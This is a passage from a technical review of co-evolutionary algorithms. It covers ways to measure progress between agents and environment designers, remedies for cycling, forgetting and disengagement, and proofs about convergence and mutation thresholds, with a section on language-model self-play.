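| None | spread out and almost stopped |
| 2 time steps | in some runs, pairs climbed the same hill and cycled |
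| 50 time steps | clumped together and raced across the whole line |

Without a delay, the species also stopped when the landscape had 50 fixed hills. Each settled where the others hardly affected it, even if there was better ground further away. Ebner and colleagues call the constant movement at long delays an arms race, but the species were not getting better at anything. The model has no agents or environments, so we can infer little from its delays about how often a real designer should change its mazes. It does show that the same climbing rule can lead to a standstill, a cycle or endless movement, depending only on how quickly each species affects the others.

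A standstill can also mean both sides have reached the best they can do. Fitness values cannot distinguish the two cases. Replaying the run's own champions cannot either, because they all come from the same part of the search space.

### Plots of current against ancestral opponents

If fitness compares candidates only with their contemporaries, one remedy is to test them against earlier generations. Cliff and Miller proposed this in 1995 as CIAO, "current individual against ancestral opponents". During the run, the program saves the best agent and the best environment of every generation. Afterwards, it runs each saved agent in the saved environments from its own generation and all earlier ones, and plots the results as a grid of light and dark cells.

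For the two-door game, one generation can consist of a move by the agent and then a move by the designer.

| Agent from | Trap 0 | Trap 1 | Trap 2 | Trap 3 | Trap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | safe | caught | | | |
| Generation 2 | caught | safe | caught | | |
| Generation 3 | safe | caught | safe | caught | |
| Generation 4 | caught | safe | caught | safe | caught |

A regular cycle produces diagonal bands of equal results on the plot, because each result depends on how many generations separate the agent from the trap. An agent making lasting progress would be safe from all older traps. If results are graded, it would beat the oldest opponents by the widest margins, and the plot would shade smoothly from the distant past to the present.

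Published plots are seldom so clear. Cartlidge and Bullock sorted 22 of them by appearance.

| Pattern | Usual interpretation | Number of plots |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth gradient | lasting progress | 8 |
| Diagonal bands | regular cycling | 0 |
| Much the same shade throughout | no progress | 4 |
| Irregular blocks and stripes, or "tartan" | disputed | 10 |

Some researchers had taken tartan plots as evidence of cycling. To check this, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved rock-paper-scissors players, whose strategies they could follow directly. In the first experiment, each genome held only the probabilities of the three moves. The populations completed a cycle in about 40 generations, and the plot had diagonal bands, though these became obvious only after Cartlidge and Bullock blurred the image and traced its contours.

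In the second experiment, each player was a small program that chose its next move based on its opponent's last one. The populations still cycled, but at irregular intervals, and the plot was tartan. Finally, the researchers kept the same programs and mutations but let players reproduce at random, regardless of score, and the plot was again tartan. A tartan plot can therefore come from irregular cycling or from no adaptation at all. The researchers show only one run of each experiment, which they describe as typical, but one counterexample is enough to show that the pattern is ambiguous.

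They could tell the two apart by recording behaviour. They marked each generation in which the best player of the first population mostly chose rock, and each in which the best player of the second mostly chose paper. With selection, rock in the first population was always followed by paper in the second, although paper twice appeared without rock before it. Without selection, there was no consistent order. Someone evolving mazes could similarly record, for example, whether the misleading corridor is on the left and which way the agent tends to turn.

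### Tournaments across all generations

Nolfi and Floreano's Master Tournament extends the comparison to later generations by testing the best robot of each generation against the best opponents of every generation. If both sides made perfect progress, predators would win every match against older prey and lose every match against newer prey, so one triangle of the square grid of results would be black and the other white. In their first experiment, the black and white dots were spread about equally over both triangles.

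A tournament can also show when agents lost an ability. The tester compares how successive generations of agents did against the same opponent and looks for a generation that fails where earlier ones passed. A single failure may be due to chance, particularly if each pair meets only once and the robots start facing in random directions, as in Nolfi and Floreano's tournament. A failure that lasts for many generations is stronger evidence that the ability was lost.

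The number of matches grows with the square of the number of generations. A run of 500 generations needs 250,000 matches, which would take about 174 days on one machine at one minute per match. Miconi and Channon cut this to 2,500 matches, or about 42 hours, by using only every tenth champion. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes long trends easier to see.

This is reasonable if any cycles are much longer than the gap between samples. The two-door game returns to its starting position every two generations. If the tester keeps only generations 0, 10, 20 and so on, every saved agent goes left and every saved trap is on the left. The whole grid then shows failure, which hides the cycle. Choosing generations at irregular intervals would avoid this.

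The dominance tournament of Stanley and Miikkulainen is an alternative that needs less computation. It adds a champion to a list only if that champion beats every champion already on the list or, with two populations, every listed champion from the other population. A growing list is a sign of progress. Cartlidge warns that the method discards much information and recommends using it with a CIAO plot.

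All these methods save one champion per side. If a population of environments has gone from twenty kinds of trap to one, its champion may look the same as before.

### Cross-tests between independent runs

Nolfi and Pagliuca, following Miconi, distinguish three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is improvement against earlier ones, and global progress is improvement against all possible opponents. Fitness measures at most local progress, and a CIAO plot measures historical progress. A Master Tournament gives some indication of global progress because it also tests agents against opponents that evolved after them, which they did not train against. However, those opponents still come from the same run.

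In a cross-test, agents from one run face opponents from other runs that started with different random numbers. Miconi and Channon did this with the four populations of two runs. Several creatures had beaten every sampled opponent in their own run. Two of these also beat nearly all the sampled champions of the other populations, but others scored much lower.

The comparison also reversed the ranking of whole populations. One population had produced champions that none of the sampled opponents in their own run could beat, while a population in the other run had produced no such champions. Yet the second population did far better in the cross-test for most of the run, apparently because the unbeaten creatures had faced weak competition. This is consistent with a mediocre stable state, though a low score alone does not show that the population had stopped improving.

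Historical progress can be a poor guide to which method trains better robots. Miconi and Channon describe a 1998 experiment in which Nolfi and Floreano found that robots tested against past champions improved more steadily on their own ancestors. In some circumstances, these robots still lost to robots that had evolved without those tests.

Nolfi and Pagliuca's 2025 study used tournaments and cross-tests on 40 runs of predator and prey evolution, ten with each of four methods designed to produce lasting progress. All four produced better robots in the long term, but with three of them the robots got worse in some phases. Each run lasted 75 billion simulation steps, so neither special methods nor long training guarantees that the latest robot is the best.

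They then ran the 40 best predators against the 40 best prey. An average over so many opponents is hard to raise with one trick, but it can hide a serious weakness. One predator that was effective in general spun harmlessly on the spot when it faced a prey that moved back and forth. A tester should therefore look at the worst pairings as well as the average, and rerun them to rule out bad luck.

Independent runs still share a simulator, an encoding and usually a training method. If the genome cannot encode a staircase, no run will produce one, so agents from every run may fail on stairs and no cross-test will reveal it.

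### Held-out environments

Environments from outside the search can reveal such shared gaps. The tester chooses them in advance, keeps them out of training, and runs saved agents from different generations in them. Because the test stays the same, a rising curve again means that later agents perform better on it. Hillis had the ideal version of this test, since he could run the best sorting network of each generation on every possible input.

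For most agents the set has to be a sample, and Cartlidge points out two ways it can go wrong. If the environments are all too easy or too hard, every agent gets the same score. The standard mazes were too easy in this way for COvolve's latest agent and its mixture. If the environments share a bias, an agent can do well by exploiting it, as a tennis player might against a field of right-handed opponents. He adds that choosing a good fixed test can be as hard as writing a good fitness function, and many people try co-evolution because writing one is hard.

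Held-out environments measure only the agent. Judging the designer requires a fixed set of agents that play no part in the run. If later environments defeat more of these agents and are still solvable, the designer has improved. If they defeat only the agent in the run, the designer has probably specialised against that agent.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If someone checks the results on it after every run and changes the mutation rate or the fitness function to improve them, the set has become part of the search. A second held-out set, used only once, at the end, guards against this.

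### Language models that set their own tasks

In recent systems, one copy of a language model proposes problems and another learns to solve them. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) reports that the proposer's problems stop becoming more varied in function early in training, around when earlier work saw the solver's ability level off. Standard measures based on wording did not detect this. The result suggests that a tester should group problems by the steps needed to solve them, because a proposer can keep rewording the same exercise.

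*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) measured something close to disengagement. With the CISPO training objective, the solver's entropy collapsed, meaning that it gave almost the same answer each time it tried a problem. Its success rate on most problems was therefore close to either 0 or 1. A proposer that looks for problems at the edge of the solver's ability gets little signal from such a solver, because few problems have a success rate in between. The solver ended up solving essentially the same share of problems as one trained with CISPO and no proposer, so the generated problems had not helped. With a different objective, the entropy stayed stable.

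Entropy also collapsed in AZR, a self-play system that *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examined. Training changed only a small share of the model's parameters. The paper raises the question of how this relates to catastrophic forgetting, the sudden loss of old skills when a neural network learns new ones, but reports no measurement of forgetting.

Surveys describe a wider range of failures, but much of this work is classification. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, lists five ways in which agents that handle images, web pages or robot arms might degrade from one round to the next. These include forgetting and curriculum collapse, in which the task generator narrows towards tasks the agent has already mastered, so each attempt teaches it less. Jiang states that the mechanisms are inferred from single runs,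 from systems that do not set their own tasks, and from work outside such loops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that argues self-play collapses by default unless the system controls what enters the training data and ties the reward to something real. This claim also concerns a mechanism, and the survey gives no failure rate for it.

Jiang reports that in a few of the systems surveyed, the model generates its own reference answers, and these became less accurate over successive rounds. The questions were also getting harder, which may explain part of the decline. Whatever the cause, a rising score in such a system could mean that more of the model's answers match its own wrong reference answers.

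There is especially little evidence on forgetting. Jiang found that only one of the self-evolving systems in the survey measured whether the agent kept its gains on tasks from earlier rounds. The visual reasoning systems that update their own weights had run for at most nine rounds, which may be too few to reveal a slow cycle. If developers saved the tasks and the model from each round, they could test current agents on past tasks and put the results in a grid, as robot researchers have done since the 1990s.

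## Methods that prevent cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Testing each saved agent in each saved environment after a run shows which abilities the agents have lost. Training against saved opponents can prevent some of these losses. Other methods keep the current opponents useful for training, either by limiting a designer that has become too strong or by keeping several kinds of environment in the population. Each method targets a particular failure, and some make another failure more likely.

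### The hall of fame

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced three widely used methods in the mid-1990s. The simplest, the hall of fame, stores the best agent and the best environment of every generation. Later agents face a few stored environments as well as the current ones, and later environments face a few stored agents. An agent that gives up an old skill then loses points, even if no current environment tests that skill. This counters forgetting and the cycles that forgetting allows.

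In the two-door game, suppose the hall of fame holds one trap on each side.

| Agent | Trap on the left | Trap on the right | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always goes right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |

If the agent faces only the left trap, always going right looks perfect, and the designer then moves the trap. If the agent is tested against each trap position, always choosing the same door has a worst score of 0, while choosing at random has a worst average score of 0.5. The designer gains nothing by moving the trap against an agent that chooses at random, so the cycle ends.

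Storing both traps is not enough, however. All three agents have a mean score of 0.5, so averaging the results across traps does not favor the coin-tosser. Fitness has to depend on the agent's score against its worst trap, averaged over repeated runs. If the coin-tosser meets each trap only once, it will be caught at least once in three out of four tests, which makes its worst score 0.

The store also has to reach back far enough. For Nolfi and Floreano's robots, the previous ten generations were probably too few.

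Testing agents against a larger store takes more computation. After 200 generations, testing 100 agents in all 200 stored environments would take 20,000 runs per generation, so programs usually draw a random sample. If five of the 200 environments test a skill that an agent has lost, a sample of ten misses all five about 77 per cent of the time, so selection works against the loss only slowly.

Old opponents can also be irrelevant. Early environments are often so easy that every agent passes them, and an agent can earn points for beating strategies that no competent opponent would use. In Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 experiment, robots that had evolved against past champions sometimes lost to robots that had not.

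### Competitive fitness sharing and shared sampling

Rosin and Belew's other two methods decide how much each result should count and which opponents to use. In competitive fitness sharing, all agents that pass an environment share one point for it:

fitness of agent i = Σ 1/Nⱼ, summed over every environment j that agent i passes.

Competitive fitness sharing gives an agent 1/Nⱼ points for each environment j it passes, where Nⱼ is the number of agents that pass that environment. Suppose agents A, B and C all pass environments 1 and 2, while agent D passes only environment 3, where the others fail. A, B and C each score 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67, and D scores 1. Under ordinary scoring, D would probably die out and its rare skill would be lost. The method therefore works against over-specialisation and mediocre stable states. In a noisy simulator, an agent that passes a nearly impossible environment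 by luck gets the whole point, so the program should rerun such tests.

Shared sampling picks a small but varied set of opponents. The program first takes the agent that passed the most environments in the last generation, then one that does well where the first did badly, and so on. In the example, it might pick A and then D, whereas a random pair could be A and B, which have the same strengths. Each of the designer's new environments is then tested against both kinds of agent in two runs instead of four.

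Lubberts and Miikkulainen (2001), in *Co-Evolving a Go-Playing Neural Network*, combined all three methods. They evolved two populations of neural networks that played go on a small board. One population had to beat as many opponents as possible, and the other had to exploit the first population's weaknesses. They also gave the weaker side extra points, one at a time, to keep the games even. They used gnugo, a go program with handwritten rules, as a benchmark.

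Networks evolved with fitness sharing, shared sampling and a hall of fame needed seven generations on average to beat gnugo. The average rose to 29 without fitness sharing, 20 without shared sampling, and 12 without the hall of fame. Lubberts and Miikkulainen do not say how many runs these averages cover, and they count generations rather than games, although a hall of fame adds games to each generation. Gnugo was also an easy opponent, since it was apparently not designed for such small boards. The experiment measures how quickly the networks learned at first, when the hall of fame held only a handful of players, so it provides little evidence about forgetting over hundreds of generations.

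They also evolved networks against gnugo alone. These needed 18 generations to beat it and then almost stopped improving, while the co-evolved networks in a typical run beat it after five and kept improving.

Sampling saves computation but leaves out results that some selection methods need. Garbus, Willkens and colleagues (2024), in *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning*, estimate the missing results from those of the candidates' relatives. Their program runs each candidate against all parents on the other side, then uses the family trees to estimate the rest. With 100 candidates and ten parents on each side, this takes about 2,000 contests instead of 10,000.

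The program estimates a result from the nearest known results, giving more weight to nearer ones. It measures distance by counting the steps between relatives in both family trees. If an agent's parent passed an environment (distance 1) and a more distant relative failed in a similar one (distance 3), the weights are 3/4 and 1/4, and the estimated success rate is 0.75. Garbus and colleagues report large savings in problem-solving tasks, particularly early in a run. In a game without a fixed measure of success, the estimates made the neural networks grow faster at first, but runs without them eventually caught up.

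Opponents can also be matched by skill, as chess tournaments do with Elo ratings, which might reduce disengagement. Garbus and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Harris and Tauritz that had mixed results and found that Elo matching often made co-evolution worse in games with cycles. A single rating per player cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Pareto archives

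A hall of fame stores champions whether or not they are still useful, whereas a Pareto archive stores candidates for what they add. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The archive keeps every agent that no other agent dominates, along with the environments in which agents perform differently.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 |
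|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Agent B | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Agent C | pass | fail | fail | fail |

The archive keeps agents A and B because each passes an environment that the other fails. It drops agent C because both A and B dominate it. It keeps environments 2 and 3 because they separate the agents, and drops 1 and 4 because they give every agent the same result. A maze without an exit would produce the same results as environment 4, so there is no reason to keep it.

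In the two-door game, the archive keeps the agent that goes left, the agent that goes right and both traps. Neither agent can replace the other, so the search no longer loses one when it finds the other. This helps with both cycling and forgetting.

Environment 1 may be the only one that tests a basic skill. If the program discards it because all current agents pass, a later agent could lose that skill without anyone noticing. The program should therefore keep any environment that has ever distinguished two agents, even after both have been replaced. Environment 4 might be solvable but too hard for the current agents, so a tester may want to try it again later.

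Under these rules the archive can become very large. With ten pass-or-fail environments, up to 252 agents can be undominated at once, and this limit rises steeply with every environment added. Noise makes the problem worse, because one lucky pass can keep a bad agent from being dominated. Researchers have proposed archives with a size limit, but these protect less against forgetting.

### Equilibrium mixtures

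An equilibrium mixture assigns each stored agent a probability of being used, whereas a Pareto archive doesn't determine which of its agents to use. The double oracle method builds such a mixture step by step. It fills in a table of results for the stored agents and environments, calculates the equilibrium of that table, and searches for a best response to each side's mixture. It then adds any candidate that improves on the equilibrium to the store and repeats the process.

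In the two-door game, starting from an agent that goes left and a trap on the left, it takes three steps.

| Step | Stored agents | Stored traps | Equilibrium | New best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | the agent is always caught | an agent that goes right |
| 2 | left, right | left | the agent always goes right | a trap on the right |
| 3 | left, right | left, right | both sides toss a coin | none |

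At this point, alternating best responses would return to the first agent. The double oracle method instead responds to the whole mixture. No door or trap does better than 0.5 against that mixture, so the method stops.

The method stops in the right place only if the search for best responses is thorough. A genetic algorithm may miss a trap, making the mixture look safer than it is. Each addition also requires more tests as the table grows. If the table holds 50 agents and 50 environments, adding one of each means testing 101 new pairs, or 10,100 runs at the 100 runs per pair that Sygkounas and colleagues used in COvolve.

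A related method, Nash memory, keeps a mixture of past strategies and updates it when the search finds a strategy that beats the mixture. It guarantees that the stored solution never moves further from equilibrium, but only in symmetric games, where both sides choose from the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. A game that pits mazes against agents is asymmetric, because the two sides have different strategies. *The Parallel Nash Memory for Asymmetric Games* (Oliehoek, de Jong and Vlassis, 2006) extends the method to such games.

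Mixtures are also harder to use in practice, because the user has to keep several agents, draw one at random for each run, and hide the draw from the designer. If the designer knows which agent was drawn before placing the trap, it will catch that agent every time.

Tests in deep learning give mixed support. COvolve's mixture kept its success rate in earlier environments where the latest agent had got worse. But PSRO, a version of double oracle in which neural networks learn the best responses, did no better overall in Song's tournament than self-play against earlier versions of the agent. In those games, training against past opponents may have mattered more than weighting them correctly.

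*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) measures progress against a marker carried over from one generation to the next, and replaces the marker only when the population meets set criteria. One threshold in these criteria depends on the size of the game and the structure of its equilibria. Users rarely know these in advance, so a controller adjusts the threshold during the run.

### Reduced virulence

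If the designer wins every contest, an archive of older, easier environments may help the agents a little, because agents that fail in all current environments can still score differently from one another in the archived ones. But the designer's lead keeps growing. A more direct remedy is to stop rewarding the designer for winning every contest.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002), took the idea from biology. A parasite that depends on its host to spread does badly if it makes the host too ill to move. They therefore gave a parasite the highest fitness when its hosts won 25 per cent of their contests, and less if the hosts won more or fewer. One simple curve with such a peak is

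fitness = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where x is the parasite's score, from 0 to 1, and v is its virulence, the score at which fitness is highest. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters of its contests has a fitness of 1. One that wins every contest has a fitness of 0.89, the same as one that wins only half. With v = 1, more wins always mean more fitness, which is the usual arrangement.

They first tried this on a game in which the player with more ones in its genome wins. Each side had 25 players. Hosts had one string of 100 bits, while parasites had two such strings and scored a point wherever either string had a one. Without selection, hosts drift towards 50 points and parasites towards 75, so the parasites have a large advantage.

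In a typical run with maximum virulence, both sides improved rapidly, then disengaged from about generation 75 to generation 450, and their scores drifted down. With moderate virulence, they stayed engaged and reached higher scores. When parasites had three strings, the two sides disengaged immediately and permanently under maximum virulence but stayed engaged in every run with moderate virulence.

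They then evolved networks to sort 13 numbers. Each network had 45 comparators, the fewest known to be enough at the time, and each parasite was a set of 40 lists. Each parasite's score, x, was relative to that of the best parasite in the population, so the best parasite always had x = 1. They ran each condition 30 times, gave all population sizes the same amount of computation, and tested the best networks on every possible input of zeros and ones.

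With 25 networks and 25 parasites, moderate virulence led to clearly better networks. The advantage was smaller with 50 on each side and smaller still with 100. One side is more likely to win every contest when both populations are small, so this pattern fits the explanation that moderate virulence prevents disengagement. However, Cartlidge and Bullock did not measure disengagement in these runs, and they call the results suggestive but not conclusive.

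Moderate virulence also has a drawback. In the first game, the hosts never reached a perfect score, and Cartlidge and Bullock suspect that this was because parasites were under pressure to hold back. Similarly, moderate virulence favours an environment that a quarter of the agents pass over one that defeats them all, even though the latter may reveal a real flaw. Cartlidge and Bullock proposed measuring how far apart the two sides are and reducing virulence only when necessary. Cartlidge later tried this adjustable version in his thesis. He also reports that reduced virulence outperformed the only competing remedies he knew of, and that combining it with methods for maintaining variety counteracted over-specialisation and mediocre stable states.

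A handicap is a simpler way to keep the contest even. The go experiment used extra points as a handicap, and a maze designer could give a weak agent more time to reach the exit. Handicaps do not change what the designer is rewarded for, but the user has to remove them before judging the agent.

### Variety through local contests

Hillis placed his sorting networks and tests on a grid so that each network met only nearby tests. Williams (2004), in *An Examination of Coevolutionary Learning*, investigated how much such local contests contribute. The hosts in his experiment were formulas that had to match the function

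u(x, y) = 1/(1 + x⁻⁴) + 1/(1 + y⁻⁴)

at 676 points, and the parasites were individual points where a formula might be wrong. A grid of 50 × 50 cells held one formula and one point per cell. A run succeeded if it produced a formula that was within 0.01 of the function at all 676 points and then survived for 50 generations.

| What determined a formula's score | Points tested per formula | Successful runs |
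|---|---|---|
| Average error on nearby evolved points | 9 | 39 of 50 |
| Average error on all evolved points | 2,500 | 26 of 50 |
| Average error on random points | 9 | 7 of 50 |
| Shared credit for each of the 676 points | 676 | 6 of 50 |
| Average error on the 676 points | 676 | 0 of 50 |

Local testing succeeded most often and needed less than one per cent as many tests as global testing. When each formula faced all evolved points, the points repeatedly moved from the centre of the map to the edges and back. Williams interprets this as the formulas repeatedly forgetting how to handle the edges. With local testing, when a weakness spreads through one area, points evolve there to exploit it, while other areas can keep different solutions.

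In all five methods, formulas competed only with their neighbours, so the table shows the benefit of local tests but not of local breeding. When Williams started all parasites at the same place, as an earlier study had done, the success rate fell from 78 per cent to roughly the 45 per cent found in that study.

Fitness sharing kept Williams's population varied but rarely succeeded, which shows that variety alone is not enough. This seems to contradict the go experiment, in which fitness sharing was the most valuable of the three methods, but it is weak evidence against fitness sharing because Williams also changed how formulas were scored. Under fitness sharing, a formula earned credit for a point only if its error was within 0.01, whereas the other methods rewarded every reduction in error.

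### Many lineages as a memory

A varied population can serve the same purpose as an archive without storing anything. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) showed this in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* using Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Host programs obtained resources by performing one of nine logic functions. A parasite could infect a host if both performed the same function, and it then took 80 per cent of the host's computing time.

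A host could escape parasites by switching to another function. The hosts moved on to harder functions rather than cycling between two simple ones, even though the harder functions earned no extra resources. The hardest function evolved in 17 of 50 runs with parasites and in none of the 50 runs without them. Zaman and colleagues attribute this to the parasites' memory. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had since given up, so a host that returned to an old function could still be infected.

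To test this explanation, they repeated the experiment but kept only one successful mutant host or parasite at each step. The hosts became no more complex than hosts without parasites. In two further tests, the parasites no longer responded to the hosts. One test used a fixed mixture of parasites from halfway through the original runs, and the other replayed the parasite changes recorded in those runs. In both tests, hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites adapted to them.

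A parasite in Avida can add a new function and keep its old ones. A single environment often can't accumulate challenges this way, so the population has to keep old and new kinds of environment side by side, for instance in different areas of a grid. A designer that keeps only one parent environment at a time can't do this, so it needs an archive of earlier environments.

### Stabilising a learned designer

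If the designer is a neural network, its population may be just one network, and its range of environments can narrow very quickly. Mediratta and colleagues made two changes to PAIRED to address this problem and a related one, in which the protagonist falls behind. The first rewards entropy, which is high when a network spreads its choices over many options. The second penalizes differences between the protagonist's choices and the antagonist's, which gives the protagonist an example to copy, since the antagonist can already solve the level.

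They trained agents on mazes with at most 25 blocks and tested them on 12 unfamiliar mazes, with five training runs per method.

| Method | Average share of test mazes solved |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 0.24 |
| PAIRED with imitation | 0.18 |
| PAIRED with the entropy reward | 0.45 |
| PAIRED with both | 0.59 |
| Robust PLR | 0.64 |

Imitation alone did not help, perhaps because a protagonist gains little by copying an antagonist that trains on the same narrow set of mazes. Letting the antagonist copy the protagonist as well reduced the share to 0.39 in the mazes, but this two-way version did best on the racing tracks. A user would therefore have to try both one-way and two-way imitation, preferably on mazes other than those used for the final test.

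Robust PLR has no learned designer and instead replays stored random levels with high estimated regret. Its results show that a simple store can match a carefully tuned designer. Unlike a hall of fame, however, the store can drop a level once the agent has mastered it, and the program may then fail to detect that the agent has forgotten it.

### Which remedy to try first

The table starts with the failure that makes the other results hardest to interpret. The first remedy in each row is usually the easier one to add.

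| Symptom | Try first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent fails, so all scores are equal | Remove impossible environments and add older ones to the tests | Reduce virulence or give the agents a handicap |
| New agents fail where old ones passed | A hall of fame sampled from the whole run | A Pareto archive |
| The same strategies keep returning | A hall of fame with worst-case scores | An equilibrium mixture |
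| Agents do well in the run but badly elsewhere | Competitive fitness sharing and local contests | Opponents from independent runs |
| A learned designer keeps making similar environments | An entropy reward | A store of random levels with high regret |
| Neither side changes much | New random environments and larger mutations | A restart from different random numbers |

If every agent passes, the designer needs more generations per turn rather than less virulence, unless the agents have reached their optimum. It is best to add one remedy at a time and repeat the cross-tests after each. The mutation rate should stay the same throughout, because it can determine whether a population keeps what it has found.

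A designer whose virulence was reduced during training should not provide the final test. Once the agent is finished, the tester can run a new search against it at full virulence, restricted to solvable environments, to look for flaws that the milder designer was not rewarded for finding.

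## What has been proved about convergence and stability

Co-evolution can find a good agent and a hard environment, then lose both a few generations later. For a few simple algorithms, theorists have proved how long the search takes and how much mutation it can tolerate before losing what it found. These proofs don't show whether the result is the one the user wanted, so this section starts with that question.

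### What counts as a solution

A solution concept is a rule that determines which agents, environments or pairs count as solutions. Sevan Ficici developed the idea for use in co-evolution in his 2004 dissertation at Brandeis University. Fitness in co-evolution depends on the opponents, so the user has to choose such a rule. Different rules can select different agents from the same success rates.

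| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.6** | 0.3 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Agent C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Agent A has the best average success rate, and agent B has the best worst case. The Nash equilibrium uses A and C with equal probability and never uses B, which gives a success rate of 0.55 in both environments. A program that selects for the average can return the wrong agent for a user who needs a good worst case, even if it converges perfectly.

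The solution concept also affects whether more searching helps. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) considered an algorithm that periodically reports the best solution it has found so far, and showed that the solution concept determines whether these reports steadily improve. The concept behind conventional co-evolution does not guarantee steady improvement, but a game-theoretic one does. Ranking agents by their average score, for example, can produce reversals. If the search finds a duplicate of environment 2, agent C overtakes A, with a mean of 0.6 against 0.5. If it then finds two duplicates of environment 1, A is ahead again. The equilibrium mixture stays the same throughout, because duplicates do not change what the designer can achieve.

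A process can reach a Nash equilibrium in every run and still produce nothing useful. If the designer's payoff is the agent's failure rate, a maze without an exit forms an equilibrium with any agent, because no agent can solve it and no other maze can make the agent fail more often.

### How long the search takes

Lehre treats a solution concept as a target set of pairs, and measures how many interactions pass before the two populations contain a pair from that set. He proved results for an algorithm called pairwise dominance. To produce one new agent and one new environment, it draws two random pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), and keeps the first if

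f(x₁, y₂) ≥ f(x₁, y₁) ≥ f(x₂, y₁).

Otherwise the algorithm keeps the second pair. The inequality is the Nash condition from the introduction, tested against one rival agent and one rival environment. Suppose agent 1 scores 0.4 in environment 1, agent 2 scores 0.3 there, and agent 1 scores 0.7 in environment 2. Neither rival is an improvement, so the algorithm keeps the first pair. It then flips each of the n bits in both genomes with probability χ/n, for an average of χ flips per genome.

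Lehre's test problem is a game in which only the number of ones in each genome matters:

f(x, y) = |y| × (|x| − βn) − αn × |x|

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of ones, and α and β are constants between 0 and 1. With n = 100, α = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the agent has 5 ones and the environment has 90 at equilibrium. Away from the equilibrium, the changes that improve each side's payoff form a loop.

| | Environment has fewer than 90 ones | Environment has more than 90 ones |
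|---|---|---|
| Agent has more than 5 ones | both lose ones | agent gains, environment loses |
| Agent has fewer than 5 ones | agent loses, environment gains | both gain ones |

Random genomes have about 50 ones, so the search starts in the upper left cell. Agents and environments both lose ones until enough agents have fewer than 5. The number of ones in the environments then rises towards 90, and Lehre stops counting the runtime when it is close enough.

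His proof divides this route into small steps called levels. For each level, he shows that the algorithm has some chance of producing a pair at the next level, that such pairs then multiply, and that the populations are unlikely to fall back to an earlier level. The time needed therefore grows only polynomially with n. If the population size grows with the logarithm of n, as the theorem allows, increasing n from 100 bits to 200 roughly triples the bound on this time, while the number of possible genomes rises from 2¹⁰⁰ to 2²⁰⁰.

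The bound describes how the number of interactions grows, but it is far too loose to predict that number. For n = 100, the formula requires a population of about 9,200 on each side and allows more than 10¹⁵ interactions. It also requires χ to be below about 0.012, so only about one genome in 80 mutates. The theorem covers only games with the equilibrium near one corner, where α is above 0.8 and β is small, and it guarantees only an approximate solution. Lehre attributes these restrictions to his analysis, because in his experiments the algorithm found the exact equilibrium for any α and β with suitable parameters. Later papers have proved similar results for other algorithms and classes of games.

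### The error threshold

Lehre also proved that too much mutation makes pairwise dominance fail on almost any problem. If the mutation rate χ is a constant above ln 2 (about 0.69 flips per genome), the algorithm almost certainly takes time exponential in n. The only condition on the problem is that at least one side does not have too many solutions.

The number comes from counting offspring. The algorithm draws two candidates per side for every pair it produces, so even a perfect genome leaves fewer than two offspring per generation on average. In a long genome, the chance that an offspring has no mutation is about e^(−χ). At χ = 0.69 this chance is one half, so two offspring yield one exact copy on average and the genome barely replaces itself. At χ = 1 they yield only 0.74 exact copies, and the genome dies out faster than selection can multiply it.

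The threshold applies to the whole genome, not to each bit. The mutation probability of 0.001 per bit in Mitchell's textbook example means an average of 0.1 flips in a genome of 100 bits but 1 flip in a genome of 1,000, which is above the threshold. Lehre proved success at a rate of 0.012 and failure at 0.69, but his theorems leave the outcome open between those rates. *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) cites an experiment in which a version of the algorithm that adjusted its own mutation rate settled just below the threshold. This suggests that the useful range extends well above 0.012.

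### Games in which learning goes round in circles

Both of Lehre's theorems are about single agents and single environments. In the two-door game no such pair is an equilibrium, and both sides have to randomise. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, studied what happens in games of this kind when both sides use standard learning rules. These rules give more probability to strategies that have earned more so far, but include a penalty that keeps the player from committing entirely to one strategy. One member of the family is the replicator equation, the most widely studied model of natural selection in game theory:

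rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

Let p be the share of agents that go left and q the share of traps on the left. In the two-door game, the replicator equation gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q) and dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2p − 1).

The product p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) never changes under these two equations. At the equilibrium, where both shares are one half, it equals 0.0625. If 80 per cent of agents and half the traps start on the left, it equals 0.04, so the shares can never reach the equilibrium and both swing between 80 and 20 per cent forever.

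Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved a general version for two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium giving every strategy a positive probability. From almost every starting point, play returns infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to where it began. This holds even when the two sides have different penalties, and also in networks of players who compete in pairs. If the equilibrium mixtures leave some strategies out, the probability of playing those strategies falls toward zero and play keeps circling among the rest. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure.

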